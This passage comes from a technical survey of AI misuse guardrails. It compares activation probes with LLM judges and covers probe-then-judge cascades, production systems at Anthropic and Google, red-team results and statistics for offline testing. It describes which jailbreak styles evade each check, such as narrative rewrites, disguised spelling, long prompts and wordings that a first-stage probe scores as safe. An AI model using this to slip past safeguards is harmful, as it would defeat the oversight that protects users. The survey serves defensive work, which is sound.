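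The selected probe was better than all three judges at detecting known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues produced these jailbreaks by applying published techniques, such as adding a specially constructed string of characters, to their short attacks. The probe may have done better because many of these techniques add text around a harmful request without changing it, so one of the ten-token windows can still contain the request.

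The result was the opposite when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative that naturally included the request. An automated rater checked that the resulting answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. The rewritten prompts may contain no short passage that looks dangerous by itself, which would favour a judge that can interpret the prompt as a whole.

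Li and Xue's probe was weakest on disguised spelling. Its F1 was between 0.80 and 0.88 for categories such as text in which lookalike symbols replace letters or similar-sounding words replace the original Chinese ones. For role-play jailbreaks, its F1 was at least 0.96. These scores measure agreement with Qwen3Guard.

Cunningham and colleagues' all-layer probe missed 1.4% of attacks, a lower rate than any of the selected probe's miss rates. But the two studies covered different subjects and used different attacks and thresholds, so the comparison is weak evidence of which probe is better. Both studies also used fixed sets of attacks. Adaptive attacks, which people or programs tailor to the safeguard in use, defeat both probes and judges at substantial rates.

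### Why the results differ

The choice of judge affects the result as much as the choice of probe. Guan and colleagues' judges had only 4 and 7 billion parameters, while the model that supplied the probes' activations had 32 billion. Both judges were still more accurate than the probes on complete answers, probably because they had been trained specifically to recognise unsafe text. Kramár and colleagues' judges were larger but had no such training.

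Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their judges. Some reduced false alarms and others reduced misses, but none reduced both. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning set to the minimum, although it often reasoned for longer. A fine-tuned judge, or one with more time to reason, might have widened the judges' lead. Meta and Google have released newer models since Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5, so a probe that beat one of these older judges may not beat its successor.

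The comparison also depends on the probe's design. In the published totals, Kramár and colleagues' mean linear probe had an error 3.8 points higher than their best probe, while the best probe and the best judge differed by only 0.34 points. A study that used only the simplest probe would have greatly overstated the judges' advantage. Oldfield and colleagues' improvement of up to 10% on some categories of harm was over another probe, so it doesn't show how their method compares with a judge.

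Probes that are less accurate than a prompted judge can overtake it after further training on data from the setting where they are tested. McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes on synthetic conversations, then on real texts from the same sources as the test set. As few as 32 real texts clearly improved the probes, and with more, their mean AUROC exceeded that of the strongest judge, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data remained useful even when 256 real texts were available.

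This result favours the probes, because McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned judges the same extra examples. It also concerns AUROC, so it doesn't show that the probes would overtake the judges at an FPR of 1%. Still, it suggests that a company with its own labelled traffic should add it to the probe's training data before deciding that the probe is too inaccurate.

A difference in training data may also explain an apparent conflict with Tillman and Mossing (2025), who found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting a model. McKenzie and colleagues note that those probes were trained on real data that was more similar to the test data. They also believe they put more work into optimising their own judges' prompts.

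During generation, Li and Xue's probe had an F1 of 0.899 on Chinese data like its training data, 0.792 on Chinese adversarial prompts and 0.750 on BeaverTails, which is in English. Qwen3Guard labelled all three datasets, so a switch from model to human labels can't explain the drop. The change of language and subject is a more likely cause, although F1 also depends on how many unsafe answers each dataset contains.

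The source of the labels can still favour one check over another. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data. This gives their probes an advantage over prompted judges, which have only the written definition of "high-stakes". Fine-tuned judges that learned from the same labels are a fairer comparison because they share this advantage.

### Whether activations contain more information than the text

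A probe reads the model's internal state, so it might seem able to detect things that no judge could find in the text. But the protected model computes its activations from the text. If T is all the text the model has processed, f the computation that produces its activations and g the probe, then:

probe's verdict = g(activations) = g(f(T))

The verdict is therefore a function of the text. A judge with access to the same text, and enough ability to compute or imitate f and g, could always give the same verdict. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about the thing one wants to know:

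I(label; activations) ≤ I(label; T)

The protected model's activations are computed from the text and the model's weights, so they contain no evidence about whether an exchange is harmful that isn't already there. But they can make that evidence easier to use. A judge might need many layers of computation to work out what a request means, while a linear probe can start from what the protected model has already computed.

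The inequality describes the best possible judge, but a real one may be unable to extract what the protected model has extracted. Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, while the selected probe, which used activations from a more capable model, missed 3%. In a more extreme case, Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher. If the protected model has learned to read a cipher, its activations can reflect what the message means, even when a judge that never learned the cipher cannot decode the message.

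A probe can also be more accurate than a judge because the judge is given less text. The protected model's activations may reflect its system instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and reasoning that the judge isn't shown. A judge that reads only the answer can't interpret a riddle whose meaning depends on the question, but the model's activations for that answer also reflect the question. The judge in *Persona Guardrail* could read only about 0.4% of a million-token prompt. Giving the judge the missing text might remove the probe's advantage, but it would also raise the cost of each call.

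Most probes read a single layer, and their simple formulas can miss information that is present in the activations but hard to separate from everything else. The protected model also computes those activations to answer the user, without any instruction to look for policy violations. A judge receives the policy first, so it can use the policy when processing every part of the exchange.

Two of the comparisons come close to isolating this effect because the same model was both the judge and the source of the probe's activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error as a judge than any probe on its activations, at least under the main weighting. Llama-3.3-70B was also more accurate as a prompted judge than the probes on its activations, until the probes were trained on examples from the test setting. Under those conditions, asking the model directly in a second run gave better verdicts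 than reading a probe's score from the first run.

McKenzie and colleagues do not settle whether some dangerous states can be detected only from inside a model. That question matters most for properties of the model itself, such as whether it is deceiving the user, because two models could write the same answer for different reasons. For the misuse that these studies tested, the evidence is usually in the text of the exchange. A more capable judge could therefore outperform a probe that beats today's small judges, although the probe may also improve if the model it protects is more capable and has more informative activations.

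## Using a probe first and a judge for uncertain cases

A company can run a probe, which costs almost nothing, on all its traffic and call a judge, which makes fewer mistakes, only for the exchanges where the probe's result is uncertain. This is called a cascade, and the share of traffic that reaches the judge is the escalation rate. Researchers at Anthropic and Google have each built cascades that made fewer errors on their test data than the judge did alone, at a small fraction of its cost.

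### Clear, escalate or block

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The guardrail clears a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the guardrail calls the judge and follows its verdict. A history question about the Equifax breach might well fall in this middle band, because it shares much of its vocabulary with an attack.

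In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a cascade with no upper threshold. The first stage can clear a prompt but can't block one, so the guardrail refuses a prompt only if the judge also flags it. This suits a probe that raises too many false alarms to block prompts on its own. The judge also has to process obvious attacks, but these are too rare in ordinary traffic to add much to the cost.

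To choose their two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every labelled example to the judge. They then let the probe decide more and more of the examples, clearing those with the lowest scores and blocking those with the highest, and record how each step changes the weighted error. Steps at one end of the ranking don't affect the other, so they can find the best pair of thresholds for any budget by repeatedly taking the step that adds the least error per judge call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the judge is wrong. A company could meet a budget between two such pairs by picking one at random for each prompt, but an attacker could then resend a prompt until the more lenient pair was used.

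McKenzie and colleagues instead rank the probe's scores, send the judge a fixed percentage of cases closest to the median, and average the two scores for those cases. This worked in their tests, where half the conversations were high-stakes and the median therefore lay near the boundary between the two classes. In live traffic where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so the same rule would send ordinary conversations to the judge and leave the suspicious ones to the probe. A deployed cascade therefore needs thresholds based on the score itself.

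### What a cascade saves

The average cost of checking an exchange is:

average cost = probe cost + escalation rate × judge cost

If the probe escalates 5.5% of prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B would cost about $7 per million incoming prompts, compared with the $129 that Waibl and colleagues measured for judging every prompt, one at a time. The cost of GPT-5.2 would fall from $490 to $27, slightly less than running Ministral 3B on every prompt. Ministral 3B is the cheapest judge in the earlier table at single-prompt prices. A company can therefore spend part of the saving on a better judge. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest human review for the second stage.

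The formula assumes that escalated exchanges cost as much to judge as average ones. If they are twice as long, the judge's cost roughly doubles. The escalation rate also depends on the traffic, so a rate measured on general chat may be much too low for a product used by security engineers.

A company that rents hardware to run its judge may save nothing by adding a probe, because the rent is the same whether the judge checks all 10,000 prompts a day or only the 550 that the probe escalates. The company could pay per call instead, but at those volumes GPT-5.2 would cost only about $147 a month to check every prompt and $8 to check the escalated ones. The probe would then save about $139 a month, which doesn't justify building it.

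Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several first stages in front of the same judge, a fine-tuned version of the largest model in their study. The task was to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The two best first stages were a linear probe with an exponential moving average and a copy of the protected model's final layer retrained as a classifier. Either one cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, but the probe did better when the whole check had to cost less than 5% as much as the judge. These costs are illustrative, because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.

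McKenzie and colleagues found smaller savings. A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as having that model judge all of them. Overall, their cascades matched a judge's accuracy at a third to a half of the cost. With their strongest judge, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade cost less but did not improve on the judge's best result. They measured accuracy by AUROC, so these savings may not hold at the low false positive rates a deployed guardrail needs.

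### Harmful exchanges the judge never reads

A judge can't correct a mistake on an exchange it doesn't receive. If the probe blocks a share B of harmful exchanges and escalates a share E, and the judge catches a share J of those it receives, the cascade's true positive rate is:

TPR = B + E × J

Even a perfect judge can't raise this above B + E. It also can't correct the false alarm when the probe blocks a harmless exchange outright.

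Suppose again that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Suppose also that the probe never blocks exchanges but escalates 95% of the harmful ones and 5.5% of the harmless ones to the judge.

| Guardrail | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on all traffic | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
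| Cascade, independent errors | about 86 | 550 | 13% |
| Cascade, completely overlapping errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Cascade with a perfect judge | 95 | 0 | 100% |

If the probe and the judge make errors independently, the cascade misses about four more harmful exchanges than the judge alone but raises 95% fewer false alarms, because both checks must wrongly flag a harmless exchange to raise one. If the probe makes every error the judge makes, the cascade gives the same results as the judge alone, and its only benefit is lower cost.

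*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, derives the same rule that when errors are independent and both stages must flag an input to raise an alarm, the stages' TPRs and FPRs each multiply. It warns that two prompts to models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, which removes the benefit. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It simulated a cascade in which a model checked a short stretch of an agent's planned actions and escalated uncertain cases to a second reading of a longer stretch. The cascade improved on a single short reading in only two of six settings, at 12% to 23% extra cost, even though the thresholds had been tuned on the test data.

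Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that, at low escalation thresholds, their cascades were often slightly more accurate than the judge alone, even though the cascades didn't combine the two stages' scores. They think the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the judge would have wrongly flagged and few of the harmful ones it would have caught.

Results from a fixed test set may not hold against attackers, because the people who wrote the prompts didn't know about the first stage. An attacker who finds a wording that the probe scores as clearly safe bypasses the judge, however good the judge is. In Google's tests, the mean linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts at its own blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold to escalate more of these attacks would also send the judge many more harmless prompts. A company should therefore evaluate a first-stage probe by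 the attacks it misses at the escalation threshold, especially the types it misses consistently.

### Delay for escalated exchanges

The average delay falls in the same proportion as the judge's cost, but the slowest exchanges still include the judge's full delay. The table assumes a judge that always takes 500 milliseconds, about the time Li and Xue measured for a guard model reading a finished answer, and leaves out the probe's own delay.

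| Escalation rate | Average added delay | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (judge alone) | 500 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 10% | 50 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 5.5% | 27.5 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 4% | 20 ms | 0 ms | 500 ms |
| 0.5% | 2.5 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |

If every judge call takes the same time, escalating 5.5% of traffic cuts the average delay from the judge by 94.5% but leaves the 95th and 99th percentiles unchanged. A company has to escalate less than 5% of traffic to remove the judge from the 95th percentile, and less than 1% to remove it from the 99th. Real judge calls vary in length, so the cascade's 99th percentile also depends on the slower calls. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, it equals the 82nd percentile of the judge's own delays.

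Agents are more likely to encounter these delays because a task can involve many checks. If an agent waits for 50 checks and each has an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, there is a 94% chance that at least one goes to the judge. In practice, escalations probably cluster by subject, so an agent fixing security bugs might wait for the judge at nearly every step, while one booking flights might never wait for it.

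Running the judge alongside generation can keep it from delaying the complete answer. In the earlier example, the protected model takes 8 milliseconds to write a token, so it writes about 62 tokens during a 500-millisecond judge call. If the probe escalates an exchange early in the answer, the server can keep generating but hold back the new text until the judge approves it, then release it all at once. The user sees a half-second pause, but the complete answer arrives no later than it would have without the judge. If the probe escalates at the last token, the user waits for the full judge call.

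The server could also keep showing text while the judge runs. This removes the pause but lets an attacker read about 62 more tokens of an answer that the probe has already flagged as suspicious.

### Why mixing the scores helps

After the judge scores an escalated exchange, the guardrail has two scores for it. Using only the judge's score discards the information in the probe's score. Averaging the two is better if the probe and the judge tend to make mistakes on different exchanges.

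Suppose two checks are equally accurate, each with random error of size σ in its scores, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error in the average of the two scores is:

σ(average) = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If ρ is 1, averaging changes nothing. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, harmful exchanges score 4σ higher than harmless ones on average, and the threshold is set to give an FPR of 0.1%. Either check alone catches 82% of harmful exchanges. Averaging the two scores raises this to 84% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 97% if the correlation is 0.3.

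Cunningham and colleagues tested this on their roughly 7,000 attack exchanges. They compared their linear probe with two fine-tuned judges, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of its size. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku judge's scores than the two judges' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku judge let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and fewer than combining the two judges, which costs more. They chose the weights for combining scores on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

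McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern on high-stakes conversations. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to their probe improved the results, even though that judge was less accurate than the probe.

This benefit may shrink if a company trains its probe on verdicts from the same judge that will review the uncertain cases. The probe then shares that judge's consistent mistakes, so both get the same cases wrong more often. Having a different judge or people label the training data should reduce this overlap.

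Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work for a general audience, also claims that probes are harder to fool, because attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that relying on a single probe for critical decisions is risky. They cite Bailey and colleagues (2025), who showed that targeted attacks can defeat probes, though often only with access to the model's weights.

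### Anthropic's production system

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer, and when the score passes a threshold, the system calls a judge fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then computes:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × judge score

Both scores are logits, meaning raw scores rather than probabilities. If the final threshold were 0, an exchange that scored 2 on the probe and −4 on the judge would have a combined score of −0.7, and the system would let it through. If the judge score were −2 instead, the combined score would be 0.2 and the system would block the exchange, although the judge alone would have let it through.

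Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe escalated. The table compares this system with the three they tested before it. Compute is relative to the oldest system, which checked inputs and outputs separately.

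| System | Relative compute | Production traffic flagged | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output judges | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One judge reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small judge, then larger judge | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and judge combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

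The drop in cost from 150 to 3.5 is the 40-fold saving described earlier. The newer judge and improved software made the first threefold cut, to about 50. Putting a smaller judge in front of the newer one reduced the cost to 27.8. The smaller judge read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of that total. The remaining 6.4 or so came from the larger judge, which read roughly 10% of exchanges.

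Replacing the small judge with a probe removed nearly all of the 77%. The probe also escalated 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10%, which accounts for the remaining fall from 6.4 to 3.5. This split is approximate, because a cost of 3.5 at a 5.5% escalation rate implies that the judge would cost 64 on all traffic, not 50, perhaps because escalated exchanges are longer than average.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a smaller protected model, because the judge would use the same amount of compute while the protected model would use less.

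Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than that of the original system, which refused an extra 0.38% of exchanges. The reduction is only about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design, which flagged 0.073%. Both intermediate systems flagged slightly less traffic than the final one. Nobody labelled the flagged exchanges, so the final system's 0.05% may include some real attacks.

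The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four systems.

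One success is too few to show that the final system is harder to break. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the single judge that read the whole exchange, 198,000 attempts would produce one success or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later tests. Expert attackers outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two judges. The red-teaming therefore supports only the conclusion that the probe made the system far cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection.

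### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their best probes with each of the three Gemini 2.5 judges. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the prompts escalated to Flash were of typical length, they made up only about 2% of all prompts.

The paper also highlights a cascade of the selected probe and Flash that had the lowest error of all. The main figure gives its escalation rate as 8%, at which the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, but an appendix gives about 3%. Both rates come from test data with far more attacks than ordinary traffic, so neither predicts the rate a company would see in production.

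Sending more cases to the judge reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because the judge began replacing correct probe verdicts with wrong ones. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even with the cost of Pro's reasoning excluded.

The confidence intervals are wide, and those of most cascades overlap. To calculate them, the researchers approximated a cascade's error as a weighted average of the probe's and the judge's:

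cascade error ≈ (1 − escalation rate) × probe error + escalation rate × judge error

A weighted average can't be lower than both of its parts, so this formula can't describe a cascade that outperforms both the probe and Flash. It treats escalated prompts as a random sample, but they are the hardest ones for the probe to classify. The intervals are therefore rough, and most of their width comes from differences between training runs of the probe. The researchers also drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best points look better than they would on new data. The cascade is probably about as accurate as Flash and much cheaper, but the evidence that it is more accurate is weak.

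Google says less than Anthropic about what it runs in production. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes against cyber misuse in production Gemini, but they do not say which design those probes use, how often they flag a case, or whether a judge reviews the flagged cases.

### Other two-stage checks

OpenAI described a two-stage check in its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second check that uses more compute runs only if it does. A topic filter escalates a student's biology homework as readily as an attack, so it probably sends more harmless traffic to the second stage than a probe trained on attacks would. However, an attacker has to hide the whole subject of the conversation to get past the filter.

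In July 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model has the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except for one change concerning finding vulnerabilities in source code. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, a probe checks all traffic and flagged conversations go to a fine-tuned judge. NeuralTrust adds that the safeguards now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs.

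A cascade can make it easier to change a rule. If the judge makes the final decision, a developer can relax a rule by updating only the judge, because the probe can keep escalating requests that the judge now allows. Forbidding something new is harder, because the developer must first train the probe to escalate it.

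## Testing a replacement offline: labels, thresholds and sample sizes

A company that wants to replace its judge with a probe, rather than keep the judge as the second stage of a cascade, can first compare the two on stored exchanges. This puts no users at risk, but the result depends on what the company counts as harm, who labels the exchanges and how many it collects. Gao recommends deciding these in writing before anyone sees a test result, so that nobody can change them to fit the result.

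### What counts as harm, and what counts as a false alarm

The definition of harm has to specify whether it covers the request, the answer or both. Suppose a user asks for a working exploit of the Equifax flaw and the model refuses. Kramár and colleagues label prompts, so they would count this as an attack, while Guan and colleagues would count it as safe because they label answers. A probe that reads the prompt and a judge that reads the finished answer could therefore disagree and both be correct.

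The wording of the definition also matters. Guan and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label answers in their jailbreak tests. They instructed it to call an answer harmful only if it gave usable information that materially helped with the harmful request. Such an answer counted as harmful even if it included a disclaimer, but general discussion of the topic did not count. One of the researchers then labelled 624 answers by hand without seeing the automated labels. The final instructions produced 9 errors, an earlier version produced 25, and an older published rubric produced 59. The older rubric's error rate of 9.5% is larger than the differences in accuracy between many of the guardrails in the published comparisons.

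Next, the company has to decide what an alarm does, because this determines how many false alarms it can accept. If an alarm leads to a refusal, the limit might be one harmless exchange in a thousand. If it sends the exchange to a human reviewer, the limit depends on how many reviewers there are. At a million exchanges a day, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, which would take 50 people to review if each can handle 200 a day.

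The company also has to choose the unit in which it counts false alarms, which could be a token, an answer, a conversation or a task. An agent may call a model many times during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. If each of n checks has an FPR of p and the checks are independent, the FPR for the task is:

task FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an FPR of 5% per check, the task's FPR is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. To keep it at 1% over ten checks, each check needs an FPR of about 0.1%.

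Checks on the same task are rarely independent, because whatever triggers one false alarm is often still in the text at the next check. Gao points out that the FPR per check therefore doesn't determine the FPR per task. If a task has ten checks, each with a 5% FPR, the task's FPR could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. Measuring the FPR per check on a larger sample doesn't narrow this range.

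The company can avoid the problem by measuring false alarms per task. It uses the probe's highest score at any point in a harmless task as the score for the whole task. If that score exceeds the threshold, the task counts as one false alarm, no matter how many individual checks exceeded it. The same method works for a probe that scores every token of an answer. It also makes the comparison with a judge fair, because a judge that reads a finished conversation once has only one chance to raise a false alarm, while the probe may have thousands.

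### Labels that don't come from the judge

A test that uses the judge's own labels measures only how well the probe imitates the judge. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful exchanges, a probe that copies it perfectly would get a perfect score and miss the same tenth.

Li and Xue's best probe reached an F1 of 0.975 against a guard model's labels, while an earlier version reached only 0.795 against human labels, even with a tuned threshold.

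The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the probe, language and subject matter also changed. To isolate the effect of the labels, Li and Xue would have to score the same probe on the same exchanges twice, once with each set of labels.

A company needs people to label its test exchanges without seeing either guardrail's verdict. Ideally, two people label each exchange separately and a third settles disagreements. If that costs too much, the company can have a language model from a different family than the judge label the exchanges and check a sample of the labels by hand, as Guan and colleagues did. The sample should include exchanges on which the probe and judge disagree, since those determine which guardrail scores better.

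The way a company finds harmful exchanges can also bias the comparison towards one guardrail. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to read about five million random exchanges to find 500 harmful ones. Exchanges that the judge has already flagged are easier to collect, but testing only on those would give the judge a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% by construction. Testing only on attacks known to have got past the judge would give it a TPR of 0%. Attacks written by experts, reports from users and incidents found by other means are better sources, because they were not chosen using either guardrail's output.

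Harmful exchanges can also stop being harmful when a team modifies them to create more test cases, so the team has to check the new versions, as Kramár and colleagues did for the attacks they rewrote as narratives.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the measurement of a low FPR. Suppose 0.5% of the exchanges labelled harmless are harmful. A perfect guardrail would flag all of them and appear to have an FPR of 0.5%, five times a limit of 0.1%. Someone should therefore reread every exchange labelled harmless that either guardrail flags. This takes little time, because a usable guardrail flags few of them.

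### Setting thresholds on separate data

A threshold chosen on the test data will look better than it is, because it fits the accidents of that sample. The company therefore needs at least three separate datasets: one to train the probe, one to set the thresholds (the calibration set) and one to test the result.

These sets are hard to keep separate because the same request can appear in different forms. Kramár and colleagues collected 2,147 requests for their long-prompt attacks, but removed 1,711 that matched requests in the short prompts they had used for training, leaving 436. In a dataset Gao examined, 207 of the 969 requests in the published test set also appeared in the training set. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all the answers to a given prompt in the same set.

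The size of the calibration set limits how low an FPR the company can guarantee. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest score of any harmless case and raise an alarm only above it. Suppose the threshold's true FPR were a or higher. Then each harmless case had at least a chance a of scoring above it, and the probability that none of m independent cases did so is at most (1 − a)^m. For 95% confidence that the true FPR is below a, this probability must be no more than 5%:

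(1 − a)^m ≤ 0.05

m ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − a)

The table gives the minimum number of harmless cases for several limits. The last column shows how many the company needs if it sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that one calibration case exceeds it.

| Highest acceptable FPR | Harmless cases, none above the threshold | Harmless cases, one above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
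| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

These sample sizes are the minimum needed to guarantee any threshold, and that threshold may be much stricter than necessary. With 2,995 cases, setting the threshold at the highest score gives an average FPR of about 0.03%, a third of the limit, so the probe misses harmful exchanges that a lower threshold would catch. A larger calibration set lets the company lower the threshold and bring the FPR closer to the limit without losing the guarantee.

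The cases also have to be independent and resemble the traffic the guardrail will check. Three thousand messages from one user aren't three thousand independent cases, and if the unit is a conversation, the company needs 2,995 conversations. Harmless cases are easy to collect. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 exchanges contains 0.3 harmful ones on average. But one harmful exchange with a very high score could set the threshold, so someone should read the highest-scoring exchanges and remove any that are harmful.

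Published tests often use far fewer cases. Guan and colleagues set their thresholds for complete answers on 51 harmless ones, too few to guarantee an FPR of 5%. They had 28 for checks during generation, one fewer than the minimum needed to guarantee 10%. When they aimed for 5% on complete answers, the actual FPR on the test data was 5.6% for the guard model Qwen3Guard, 12.2% for the rolling probe and 19.0% for the mean probe.

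Chance variation in a small sample probably doesn't explain the last figure. If the 51 answers had been independent and similar to the test answers, a threshold with a true FPR of 19% would have had less than a 1% chance of producing no more than three false positives among them. One possible explanation is that several answers responded to the same prompt, which would leave fewer than 51 independent cases.

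These differences can change which guardrail appears better. At the 5% target, the mean probe caught 98.6% of harmful answers and Qwen3Guard caught 96.8%, but the probe wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless ones. A fairer comparison uses results with similar actual FPRs, even if their targets differed. At its 1% target, the rolling probe had an actual FPR of 6.8% and caught 92.8% of harmful answers. Qwen3Guard caught 4 percentage points more at an FPR of 5.6%, and a fine-tuned judge caught 5.5 points more at 6.2%.

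A company should therefore report two results. The first uses the thresholds it set in advance, since it would deploy those. For the second, it adjusts the probe's threshold until the probe and the judge flag the same share of harmless test cases, then compares their TPRs. A judge that answers only yes or no has a fixed FPR, so the probe has to match it. The second result shows which guardrail better separates harmful from harmless exchanges at that FPR, but it can't replace the first because it uses the test data to choose a threshold.

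Comparing two very low FPRs takes more data than showing that one is below a limit. Suppose that, out of 10,000 harmless exchanges, 18 trigger only the probe and 12 trigger only the judge. The probe's FPR is then 0.06 percentage points higher than the judge's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 points lower to 0.17 points higher. If the company's limit is an FPR of 0.1%, this test can't rule out that the difference alone is larger than the limit.

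### How much worse the probe may be

After setting the thresholds, the company runs both guardrails on the same harmful exchanges and records all four combinations of verdicts. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Probe catches | Probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge catches | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Judge misses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

The judge catches 90% of the exchanges and the probe 88%. The difference comes entirely from the 50 exchanges on which they disagree. If b is the number that only the judge catches, c the number that only the probe catches and n the total, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

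difference = (c − b) ÷ n = (20 − 30) ÷ 500 = −2 percentage points

interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The square root is about 7.06, so the interval extends 2.8 points to either side, from −4.8 to +0.8. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the two guardrails are equally good, so it does not justify switching off the judge.

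This would be a mistake, because the same interval also includes a loss of 4.8 points. A small test nearly always fails to find a significant difference, so a company that relied on a significance test could justify replacing its judge by collecting less data.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Before the test, the company chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept. With a margin of 3 points, the probe passes only if the whole interval lies above −3. This probe fails because the lower end of its interval is −4.8. It may still be acceptable, since the true loss could be 1 point or zero, so the company needs to test more cases.

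The number it needs depends on how often the guardrails disagree. If d is the share of harmful exchanges on which they disagree, L the probe's true loss and M the margin, the probe has an 80% chance of passing with about this many harmful cases:

n ≈ 7.84 × (d − L²) ÷ (M − L)²

The 7.84 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. The table applies to guardrails that disagree on 10% of harmful exchanges, as in the example.

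| Probe's true loss | Harmful cases for a 5-point margin | Harmful cases for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 310 | 870 |
| 1 point | 490 | 1,960 |
| 2 points | 870 | 7,800 |

If the probe's true catch rate for harmful exchanges is 2 points lower than the judge's, showing that the loss is under 3 points takes about 7,800 cases. A company that can't collect that many can improve the probe, keep the judge or accept a wider margin, provided it chooses that margin before seeing the results.

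Running both guardrails on the same exchanges reduces the number of exchanges needed. If the company had tested the judge on 500 harmful exchanges and the probe on a different 500, the interval would have extended 3.9 points to either side instead of 2.8. The company would have needed about twice as many exchanges in each group to get the same precision.

The margin is a decision about risk and can't be derived from statistics. In the example, the judge misses 50 harmful exchanges, and a loss of 3 percentage points would add 15, an increase of 30%. That may be acceptable for insults but not for instructions on making a weapon. The company should also keep the original judge's results as a baseline for later replacements. If it compares each new version only with the previous one, five replacements that each lose 3 points could all pass their tests, but the last would have a detection rate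 15 points below the judge's.

### Repeating the test for each kind of traffic

An average can hide a serious weakness, such as the mean linear probe's failure on long attacks or the trouble Li and Xue's probe had with disguised spelling. If a test covers ten types of harm equally, an overall detection rate 2 points below the judge's could mean that the probe matches the judge on nine types and is 20 points worse on the tenth.

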